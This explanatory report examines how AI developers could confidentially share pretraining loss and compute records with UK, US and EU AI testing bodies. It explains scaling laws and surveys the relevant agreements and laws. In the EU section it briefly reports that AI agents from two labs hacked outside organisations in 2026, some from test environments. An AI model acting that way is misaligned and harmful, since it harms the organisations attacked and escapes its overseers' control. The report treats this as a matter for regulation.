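# Confidential sharing of pretraining loss curves with government AI testing institutes

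## Pretraining loss and the public bodies that might receive it

Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn most of what they know by predicting text. Developers score each new model on how well it predicts text it has never seen. This score is the model's pretraining loss, and a lower loss means better prediction. Developers also know how much computation each model took to train. Anyone with both figures for a series of models could work out whether extra computation still improves prediction at the rate it used to.

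Outsiders have seen little of either record. OpenAI published its losses by date on 22 November 2026 and Anthropic did so on 4 December, but neither company published the computation behind them. A developer could fill the gap by sharing the records confidentially with a public body, on terms that limit who may see them and what the body may publish. No published agreement currently provides for this. The obvious recipients are the bodies that already test AI models for governments, namely the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (which has just changed its name) and the EU AI Office.

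### How a developer computes the loss

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. The developer has the model predict what comes next at each point in a very large body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training program slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the right continuation more probable. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the OpenAI post that accompanied the company's figures, Pachocki (2026) treats this process as the source of a modern model's intelligence and most other techniques as ways of harnessing it.

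Post-training is everything the developer does to the model after pretraining. It is mainly reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program reinforces the attempts that succeed. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), the post that released Anthropic's figures, explains that models learn at this stage to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants. According to *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026), pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training lets the model access it, and the harness (the software that connects a model to tools and files) lets the model apply it. Pretraining loss measures only the knowledge gained in pretraining, so a developer can improve a product a great deal through post-training without changing the loss.

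Software cuts text into tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, before a model processes it. The model then assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The penalty for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is 0 if that probability was 1 and 0.69 if it was one half. Each further halving adds another 0.69, so the penalty is large when the model gave the correct token a probability near zero.

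Raschka's example is the sentence "I really like chocolate". The probabilities below, for two models, are invented and assume that each word is one token. The first word is left out because nothing comes before it.

| Token to predict | Text before it | Model A: probability | Model A: penalty | Model B: probability | Model B: penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| really | I | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.04 | 3.22 |
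| like | I really | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| chocolate | I really like | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| **Average (the loss)** | | | **3.38** | | **2.38** |

Model B has the lower loss because it assigned a higher probability to every word. Real measurements work the same way but use a much longer text, and the losses of real models from neighbouring generations differ by much less than one point.

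Perplexity is the same result on another scale, equal to e (about 2.718) raised to the loss. Model A's perplexity is e^3.38, or about 29, and Model B's is e^2.38, or about 11. Model A's prediction at each step was roughly as uncertain as a choice among 29 equally likely tokens. Loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so OpenAI's chart labels it "log-perplexity". It is also called "cross-entropy".

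Pachocki and Kaplan both also speak of compression, which has an exact mathematical link to prediction. A result Claude Shannon proved in 1948 implies that if a model gives a text probability p, the text can be stored in about −log₂ p bits, so a better predictor can compress text further. The three predicted words above take about 14.6 bits with Model A and about 10.3 with Model B.

A loss figure means little unless the reader knows what text it was measured on. That text has to be held out, meaning that the developer uses it only for measurement and never for training, since a model could score well on text it had memorised. It also has to be the same for every model being compared. OpenAI used a fixed dataset from its own codebase for all 13 models on its chart, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis from the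 evaluation organisation METR. Private code is a sensible choice, because copies are less likely to appear in training data that the company collected from the web. But computer code is more regular than prose, so a loss on code cannot be compared with a loss on prose.

A second difficulty is that the loss depends on how the text is split into tokens. Suppose another developer's software splits "chocolate" into two tokens, and that developer's model gives the whole sentence exactly the probability that Model A gave it. The total penalty is still 10.13, but it is now divided by four tokens instead of three, so the loss is 2.53 instead of 3.38. The second model looks much better even though its predictions were no better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, names two obvious problems with the measure. One is that tokens, data and training methods differ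 between model families, and the other is that the measure covers only pretraining. Dividing the total penalty by the number of characters or bytes solves only the token problem. Mowshowitz argues that comparison between companies can wait, because how the loss changes within one company's family of models matters most at first. That seems right for the question of a slowdown, which is about whether a developer's newer models improve on its older ones as much as they should.

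### Why each step buys less

How much pretraining loss should fall depends on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of the kind that AI chips perform. A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens of text needs about 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

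Researchers have found that loss falls with compute along a smooth curve, and they call the fitted formula a scaling law. Kaplan was the first author of the 2020 paper that made such laws famous. A common form is:

L(C) = E + k·C^(−a)

- L(C) is the loss, on a given held-out text, of a model trained with compute C.
- C is the training compute in FLOP.
- E is the loss floor, the part that no amount of scaling would remove. Text is partly unpredictable. People really like many things besides chocolate, and no predictor could always know which one a writer had in mind.
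- k sets how far above the floor the curve lies at a given amount of compute.
- a is a positive number, usually well below 1, that sets how fast the loss approaches the floor.

The values of E, k and a come from fitting the formula to models a developer has already trained. They hold for one held-out text and one recipe (the architecture, data mix and training settings), so a better recipe gives a different curve.

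The formula implies diminishing returns from the start. Multiplying compute by ten multiplies the removable part of the loss, L − E, by 10^(−a), whatever the starting point. The same fraction goes each time, but it is a fraction of a shrinking amount. With invented values of E = 1, a = 0.1 and k of about 200, every tenfold increase removes about 21% of what is left above the floor:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss | Fall from the row above |
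|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 2.000 | |
| 10^24 | 1.794 | 0.206 |
| 10^25 | 1.631 | 0.163 |
| 10^26 | 1.501 | 0.130 |
| 10^27 | 1.398 | 0.103 |

The last step brings half the improvement of the first and takes a thousand times as much additional compute, so each hundredth of a point requires about 2,000 times as much compute. Every model in the table lies exactly on the curve, even though the losses plotted in order would form a line that levels off. A model would show a failure of scaling if its loss were clearly above the value the formula gave for its compute.

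Developers can make that comparison themselves, and at least one has described doing it. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes how the company fitted a formula of this kind to smaller models, each using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on internal code. The report charts the result but gives compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers could see that the forecast had worked without learning how much compute any of the models had used.

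### The three bodies

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. Its staff test advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and study how well safeguards work. It has no statutory power to demand a developer's records, so it depends on companies' consent.

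Its American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has had three names. Older NIST announcements call it first the US AI Safety Institute and then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest change follows an executive order of 29 September 2026 in which President Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Dickey noted the next day, in *AI by any other name?*, that the order left legal definitions unchanged for now. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order defines the new term by pointing to the existing statutory definition of AI. "SI" in a federal document therefore means what "AI" meant before,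 and does not imply that a system surpasses people. NIST had adopted "SI" by 24 November, when it sought comments on a draft called *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), but the name CAISI still appears on the center's own page.

NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing commercial systems. The center works through voluntary agreements with developers, and its evaluations of national-security risks focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Pretraining loss is not itself a demonstrable risk, so it fits better under another of the center's tasks, assessing the capabilities of American and rival systems and the state of international competition.

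CAISI cannot compel developers to share anything, and an executive order of June 2026 kept early government access to models voluntary and said it should not be read as a licensing requirement, as The Washington Times (2026) reported. According to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News (2026), the center has $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. Its acting director also heads NIST, and it has stopped publishing its research, the story says. Two former officials, who spoke anonymously, said the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office.

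The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which created it in 2024. It oversees the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Unlike the British and American bodies, it is a regulator, and only it is backed by compulsory powers. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to require information from the providers of these models and fine those that refuse.

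### The reports of a plateau in 2024

The question of who should see these records dates to November 2024, when several news organisations reported that scaling was yielding smaller gains. The Information wrote that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported disappointing results at Google and Anthropic too. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start another company, told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied online that there was no wall.

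Much of the coverage cited scaling laws without specifying what had slowed down. Loss might have been falling more slowly than the formulas predicted. It might also have been falling on schedule while scores on coding or reasoning tests flattened, or users might simply have found the new models a smaller improvement. These possibilities have different causes. If the laws had failed, developers would have had reason to doubt that larger training runs were worth their cost. If users were merely less impressed, the reason might have been just the diminishing returns that the laws had always implied.

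Only the developers had the records of loss and compute that would have distinguished the first possibility from the others. Outsiders had benchmark scores, prices, release dates and claims from people with a financial or reputational stake. Companies had a commercial reason to keep the curves private. Even while publishing OpenAI's, Pachocki acknowledges that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. Two years after the plateau reports, Raschka welcomed OpenAI's chart as rare transparency from a closed lab and asked for the same plot with training FLOPs on the horizontal axis.

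## What developers already share with governments

Developers already give governments a fair amount of access to their models and a little access to their documents. British and American testers try out new models, often before release, and the EU AI Office has begun sending developers formal questions. But no published agreement or law mentions loss-versus-compute data, meaning the losses of several models or training runs, each paired with its training compute. Some of the agreements would allow developers to share it, and the AI Office could probably demand at least the compute figures.

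### Models, records and the right to refuse

Giving a tester "access" can mean letting them send prompts to a model and study the answers. It can also mean letting them see the training records, which show how the developer made the model, including how much computation the training took and what loss it reached.

Model access could supply at most half of the data. If the developer's interface returns the probability of each token, a tester can run a text through the model and calculate the loss as in the chocolate example. The tester would need the model as it was before post-training, which alters the probabilities. However, prompting the model would not reliably reveal the training compute. The rule of thumb for estimating compute is little help because companies seldom publish parameter or token counts for their best models, so an institute would need the developer's records to get those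 figures.

It also matters whether the developer can refuse. A company that shares voluntarily can set conditions, or stop if relations worsen. A regulator with legal powers can compel disclosure, but only of what the law covers, whereas a voluntary agreement can cover anything both sides accept. The main arrangements show that compulsory access need not be deeper than voluntary access, though people who discuss "government access" often assume it must be.

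| Arrangement | Can the developer refuse? | What the government sees |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's agreements with developers | Yes | Mainly models, plus some technical documents |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (2024) | Yes | Records of risk management, at the company's discretion |
| CAISI's agreements with developers | Yes | Mainly models |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Yes | Nothing directly |
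| EU AI Act, Article 91 | No | Records |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | No | Models |
| California's SB 53 | No | Summaries of risk assessments |
| US reporting rule under the 2023 executive order (revoked) | No | Records of the largest training runs |

### The British agreements

The British government has published memoranda of understanding with Anthropic (February 2025), OpenAI (July 2025) and Google DeepMind (December 2025). They are statements of intent without legal force, and much of their text covers other matters, such as using AI in public services. But the OpenAI memorandum provides for sharing technical information with UK AISI to improve the government's understanding of AI's capabilities and security risks. In December 2025 Google DeepMind also announced a research agreement with the institute itself, under which the company would share access to its proprietary models, data and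 ideas.

A record of loss and compute is technical information about capabilities, and it is certainly proprietary data, so either text could cover it. Neither obliges the company to share any particular record, so the company could decline if the institute asked for the curves.

In September 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each described how the British and American institutes had tested their safeguards against misuse. Anthropic had given the institutes versions of its models with protections removed, along with internal documentation of how the safeguards worked and where they were known to be weak. This is a precedent for giving sensitive records to a public body in confidence, but the incentive was different. Anthropic got back a list of flaws it could fix, while a developer that shared its loss curve would learn little from doing so.

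In May 2024, 16 companies made a broader promise by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul that Britain co-hosted. They agreed to be open about how they assess and manage severe risks, except where publication would increase risk or reveal too much commercial information. They should still share the sensitive details with trusted actors, including their home governments, "as appropriate". This confidential sharing covers risk management, so it would include a loss curve only if a company used the curve to predict dangerous capabilities. The phrase "as appropriate" also leaves the decision with the company.

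### The American agreements

The US institute signed its first agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company's memorandum set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after their release. The agreements also provided for joint research on how to evaluate capabilities and risks.

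The first results came within months, in late 2024, when the American and British institutes published joint tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1. The tests measured how well the models performed tasks in biology, cybersecurity and software development. An institute with access to a model can run such tests without knowing anything about how the developer trained it.

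CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the work as pre-deployment evaluations and "targeted research" to better assess frontier capabilities and improve AI security. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* adds that CAISI can also assess models after release, and that developers may supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. The trade publication MeriTalk reported that CAISI had also renegotiated its two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

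The provisions on evaluation would not cover a loss curve, because they concern the testing of a particular model. The research provisions might cover one, since a study of how quickly models improve as developers use more compute is research on frontier capabilities in any ordinary sense. NIST's releases only summarise the agreements, so the full terms may be wider or narrower than the summaries suggest. Even on a generous reading, the agreements would allow a developer to share the data but not require it.

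The executive order of June 2026 does not much change what developers share with governments. According to the accounting firm EY, its provisions include a review period before release and a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches. Both concern what a finished model can do and the software flaws it might find or exploit.

### The White House accord

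On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a short document with the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia all signed. The accord calls for "four layers of controls and audits" at each company, and the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* reproduces most of the wording:

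1. Internal controls monitor the models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", and ensure that models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing.
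4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors.

The accord's reports go to the company's board, and none of its layers involves sending anything to a government. The first layer covers the monitoring of capabilities during training. A company could reasonably count its loss records among these controls, since developers watch loss during pretraining, but the accord's examples are specific dangers, and a slowdown in scaling is not one of them. An auditor might see the loss records, much as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal evidence that Anthropic could redact before publication.

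The accord also lacks legal force. It creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump, who called it morally binding, said AI firms should police themselves (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If the accord does lead to more, it will most likely be through the regular meetings it requires the companies to hold to update safety standards and best practices (webindia123, 2026, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*). They could agree there on a common way to report loss and compute. The accord also allows that lawmakers may one day codify its measures.

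### The EU's power to ask

The EU AI Act sets stricter rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is one of them.

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission require documents and information from a provider. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before the request is sent. If a formal request goes unanswered, the Commission can issue another and eventually impose a fine, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

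Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model when the information obtained under Article 91 is not enough to judge whether the provider complies with the Act, or when the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can request access through the developer's API or by other technical means, including source code, and can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. If they had access to token probabilities, those experts could measure the model's loss on text of their own.

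The maximum fine under the Act is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

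### Whether that power reaches a loss curve

Providers must already keep technical documentation that states how much compute they used in training, for example in floating-point operations, and give it to the AI Office on request. The office can therefore ask for the compute figure that OpenAI and Anthropic left out of their charts.

The Act never mentions loss, so it is less clear whether loss is covered. The documentation also has to include "other relevant details related to the training" and, for models with systemic risk, the results of evaluations. The Commission could argue that loss on held-out text falls into one of these categories. If that argument failed, the Commission could still request loss under Article 91, provided it needed the information to assess whether the provider is complying with the Act.

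That condition is the main difficulty. Whether AI scaling is slowing is a question about a whole industry, but the Commission would have to tie its request to one of the provider's duties. The most promising candidate is forecasting. Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the Act. The code's safety chapter requires them to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier of systemic risk their models have reached so far, justify the estimate and set out its assumptions. A developer that forecasts its models' future abilities would presumably look at its own scaling curve, and the AI Office could ask to see it. The Act's scientific panel of independent experts, which advises the office on methods for evaluating capabilities, among other things, can also ask the Commission to request information that the panel needs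 for its work.

A company could argue that the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. Scaling laws depend on such work, including the small models behind OpenAI's GPT-4 forecast, which users never saw. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a model's life as beginning with its large pretraining run. This supports access to the training records of a model that the company later releases, but not to records of separate experiments.

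Lawyers are already arguing about whether the EU AI Act covers a model that escapes during testing. The question arose after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked outside organisations in the summer of 2026, some of them from test environments, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). A broad reading of the Act would also strengthen the case for seeing development records. For now, a request for the loss and compute of models on the EU market looks defensible, but a request for the complete curve, including every small run behind it, would be easier to challenge.

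### What the AI Office has asked for so far

The Commission's first requests were not about scaling, and some reports have described them inaccurately. More than 30 companies received requests about copyright, but Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, writes that the requests to these companies also covered safety and security. Mills also gives the wrong date for the requests, 1 September.

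Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, dates the requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55, which include evaluating their models and protecting them from theft. Euractiv reported on the requests by 26 August, based on an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner. It said the Commission had asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules and had separately asked some developers of the most advanced models about security. Virkkunen did not name those developers, but said the Commission had not written to every developer of the most advanced models because it had been in close dialogue with some for months.

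The September date seems to come from the Commission's public confirmation. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) describes a midday press briefing on 1 September at which the Commission confirmed the requests, and says they were based on Article 91. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported the same day that the EU was seeking information from dozens of companies. Later articles conflated the confirmation with the sending, and the two sets of requests with each other.

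Virkkunen told Euractiv that the security questions covered how developers protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. She gave a similar list in October when she disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes her and cites Euronews as reporting that the office sent these requests after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. Nobody has reported a question about loss or the returns to compute.

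Companies may cooperate more readily with an office that can follow up an unsatisfactory answer with a formal demand. The AI Office might therefore obtain loss data through dialogue without settling whether Article 91 entitles it to the data. UK AISI and CAISI cannot make such demands.

### The American rule that Trump revoked

For a little over a year, the United States had its own compulsory reporting scheme, which was in some ways the closest precedent for confidential sharing of training records. President Biden's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, issued in October 2023, told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that were developing very large models or planning to. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government gather information about industries important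 to national defence.

The order applied to any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to report their ongoing and planned training activities and how they protected them. They also had to report who held the model's weights (its parameters) and how the model performed in red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

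The Commerce Department ran a pilot survey in 2024. That September, its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule requiring companies to report every quarter any qualifying training run under way or planned within six months. The bureau would then have sent questions, which companies would have had 30 days to answer. The Defense Production Act's secrecy provision would have restricted publication of the answers. Trump revoked the underlying executive order on 20 January 2025, before the bureau finalized the rule.

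Neither the order nor the proposed rule mentioned loss. Questions about "ongoing or planned activities" in training could easily have covered compute, which the government needed to know to apply the threshold. The proposed rule also let the bureau ask for other information about a model's safety and reliability or about national-security concerns. An official might have stretched that category to include loss.

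The threshold would have been a bigger problem than the wording. Of the five invented models in the earlier table, which used from 10^23 to 10^27 FLOP, only the last exceeds 10^26, so the government would have learned about one point on the curve. The scaling formula has three unknowns (E, k and a), and a single model isn't enough to fit it or to tell whether that model fell short of it. A rule meant to detect a slowdown would need to cover the company's smaller and older models too. The EU's powers are better in this respect because the Commission's guidelines set the usual starting point for a general-purpose model at 10^23 FLOP, which would cover almost all of that table.

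California has a narrower, mandatory scheme. Under SB 53, in force since January 2026, large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The office must provide a confidential way to submit these summaries. They need not include loss or compute figures, so the law does not directly entitle the state to that data. It does show that a legislature can require developers to report on models the public has never used.

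### Proposals for governments to watch training

The idea that governments should track AI progress themselves is older than any of these arrangements. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, a 2021 paper by Jess Whittlestone and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, argues that ordinary policymaking is too slow for AI, and that governments should build a permanent capacity to measure what AI systems can do and how they affect society. Officials could then notice important changes early and depend less on companies for information about the field. The paper is mainly about governments doing their own measuring, but confidential access to training records would serve the same purpose by giving them information about past training runs that they can't reconstruct from outside.

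*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), by Noam Kolt, Markus Anderljung and colleagues, proposed that developers report safety-critical information to governments, other companies and civil society. Loss data might qualify if they help predict when a dangerous ability will appear, but less easily if they are used only to judge whether the industry's spending still brings the expected returns.

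Companies have since made their own proposals. On 2 June 2026, OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint for federal law. It would make CAISI the government's main institution for evaluating frontier models and for measuring recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. According to a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, the plan lacks the means to achieve these aims. There is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement, and the blueprint leaves CAISI to work one out later with the companies it would be measuring. CAISI would have to evaluate each model before release but could not block the release, and the developer could release the model if CAISI missed its deadline.

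Loss-versus-compute data would partly answer the first objection, because developers already record them. If AI were making AI research more productive, one would expect newer training recipes to need less compute to reach the same loss. The objection about capacity is also weaker here, because a handful of analysts could study a table of losses and compute without delaying a release, although verifying the figures would take more work. The objection that companies influence how they are measured still applies fully, since the developer chooses the text on which it measures loss.

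Anthropic went further than OpenAI on enforcement. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published eight days later, Anthropic argued that transparency alone was no longer enough. Under its plan, which the Institute for Security and Technology compares to aviation regulation, the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests. Access to models would be compulsory, but the tests would assess whether a given model is safe to release, not how fast models are improving.

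In September 2026 both companies published figures on the pace of their own work. OpenAI released internal measurements and an essay by Pachocki on 6 September, and both argued that regulators should make labs publish their progress towards recursive self-improvement. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* highlights two of the findings. OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. When a security restriction cut the computing power for one class of models by 59.2% in a week, increased allocations to other models offset about 85% of the cut. These figures are unusually detailed about compute, but they are percentages and ratios, so they do not show how many operations went into training any model.

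Anthropic followed on 17 September (Wheatley 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to track how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute. The compute measurement comes closest to the missing data but still falls short, because a company could report that half of its chips were working on pretraining without saying how many chips it had, how long the run lasted or what loss the model reached. Anthropic also plans to have outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor these figures. It mentions governments among those who would gain better visibility from the measurements, but the measurements are for publication.

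Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September that could restore some legal obligations for AI developers in the United States. According to Mills, it would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A board with that backing would be a natural recipient for training records if Congress gave it the right to ask for them.

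Pretraining loss entered the policy discussion only in late November, when Pachocki proposed it as a measure of intelligence. Kaplan discussed the proposal in December and questioned how much the measure captures.

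## What loss and compute together would show about a slowdown

Suppose a developer agreed to share its loss curve with an institute. The institute would first have to ask which curve, because AI researchers use the term for at least four records:

- Loss during one run is the loss of a single model at each point in its training.
- Loss by release date is the final loss of each of a company's models, plotted in order of release.
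- Loss against compute is the same set of final losses, plotted against training compute.
- A forecast and its result consist of the final losses of a series of small models, the loss they predict for a larger model, and the loss that the larger model reached.

### Loss during one run

The loss curve from a single run is a poor record of how much extra compute lowers loss. Cumulative compute increases throughout the run, but the curve's shape also depends on the learning rate.

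The learning rate sets how far the training program moves the parameters after each batch of predictions. A high rate speeds up learning early, but later it keeps the parameters jumping around a good solution without settling into it. Developers therefore lower the rate during the run, following a plan called the learning-rate schedule. The common "cosine" schedule reaches its maximum early and then declines gradually, typically to a tenth of that maximum.

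*Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) describes two ways in which the loss curve from a cosine schedule misleads. Halfway through a run, the learning rate is still high, so the model does worse than it would at the end of a run planned for half the length. Near the end, the loss improves because the learning rate is falling, so extending the curve would predict gains that the model would not make at such a low rate. The paper also tests a schedule that holds the rate constant for most of the run and then cuts it quickly. The loss fell sharply during the cut and ended up almost the same as with the cosine schedule, so two equally good runs can have curves with quite different shapes.

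The distortion can be large. *Anytime Pretraining* (2026) measured models partway through long cosine runs and found losses well above those of models whose schedules were tuned for the shorter lengths. Marin, an open project that publishes its training records, lowered the learning rate of an 8-billion-parameter model for 1,000 steps out of every 10,000 to get a truer measure of its progress. Even so, one developer began to worry that losses on evaluation text were not improving much.

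Several methods address this problem. *DataDecide* (2025), which compares methods of choosing training data from small experiments, fits its scaling laws only to fully trained models. *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* (2025) gives a formula that accounts for the schedule when predicting the loss throughout a run. A developer that holds the learning rate constant can also resume training from copies of the model saved at several points, lowering the rate each time, to get several comparable finished models from a single run.

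An institute that received only the raw loss curve should not treat a flat stretch as a slowdown. *Scaling with Collapse* (Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that in runs with more tokens per parameter, loss drops early and then stays flatter for longer, even when nothing is wrong.

### Records of finished models

A chart of final loss by release date avoids the problem with schedules, since every model on it has finished pretraining. It shows how quickly a company's models are improving, if the company measured them all on the same held-out text, but not why. The company may have used ten times as much compute for its latest model or the same amount, with a new recipe or an old one. Release dates also add some noise, because a company can hold back a finished model for months.

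Plotting the same losses against training compute gives the chart that Raschka asked for. An analyst can fit a scaling law to the older models and check whether the newer models' losses match its predictions. The chart still mixes models with different training recipes, though, and it has few points at the highest compute levels, where each model is very expensive to train.

A forecast paired with its result, like OpenAI's for GPT-4, is the most informative of the four records if all the models share one recipe and the developer makes the forecast before the large run. Engineers call the series of small models behind such a forecast a scaling ladder. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes one in everyday use, with models of 12 to 78 layers. Within any one experiment, the team trains every model on the same number of tokens per parameter. Engineers test each proposed change at several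 sizes because the apparent benefit of a new idea or dataset often shrinks as compute grows.

Marin's Delphi series of models is an open example. The team preregistered a forecast of the final loss for its largest model, which had 25 billion parameters and used 10^23 FLOP, according to *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, Marin's description of one of the models. The forecast took 300 times less compute than the run and was within 0.2% of the final loss. In *ArchSpace* (2026), researchers froze their fitted formulas and then trained models with up to about ten times the compute of the largest run used in the fit. The predictions were off by 0.32% on average, and all were within 0.5%.

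A record like this shows whether one recipe scaled as its developer expected, but not whether the developer's recipes are improving more slowly than before. It is also of little use if the developer could adjust the forecast afterwards or share only the forecasts that came true.

### The same loss with 30 units of compute or 100

An invented example shows why an institute would need the compute figures. Suppose a developer has fitted the scaling law L(C) = E + k·C^(−a) to its models and found E = 0.60, k = 0.30 and a = 0.10, with compute in arbitrary units. The law then predicts these losses:

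| Training compute (units) | Predicted loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 |
| 10 | 0.838 |
| 100 | 0.789 |

The developer has trained models with 1 and 10 units of compute, and both matched the law. Its next model has a loss of 0.814. On a chart of loss by date, this looks like a clear slowdown, because the previous model improved on its predecessor by 0.062 and this one improved by only 0.024.

If the new model used 30 units of compute, its loss matches the 0.814 that the law predicts, and progress was slower because the developer tripled its compute instead of multiplying it by ten. If the model used 100 units, its loss is 0.025 above the prediction, which is the loss the law gives for about 29 units. That shortfall would be a good reason to hesitate before paying for 1,000 units.

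The two cases have the same date and the same loss, so a chart of loss by date would not distinguish them.

### What "slowdown" can mean

People who say that scaling has slowed could mean at least five things. The table shows the pattern in loss and compute that would indicate each one. The figures are again invented, and they follow the same scaling law except in the row about the floor. The developer's previous model is assumed to have used 10 units of compute.

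| What happened | Pattern in the data | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The developer added less compute | Compute grew by less than in earlier generations, and the loss is on the curve | 20 units, loss 0.822 |
| Returns fell just as the law predicts | Compute grew as before, the improvement was smaller, and the loss is on the curve | 100 units, loss 0.789 |
| Results were worse than the law predicts | Several models are above the curve by more than the uncertainty in the fit | 100 units, loss 0.814; then 1,000 units, loss 0.795 against a predicted 0.750 |
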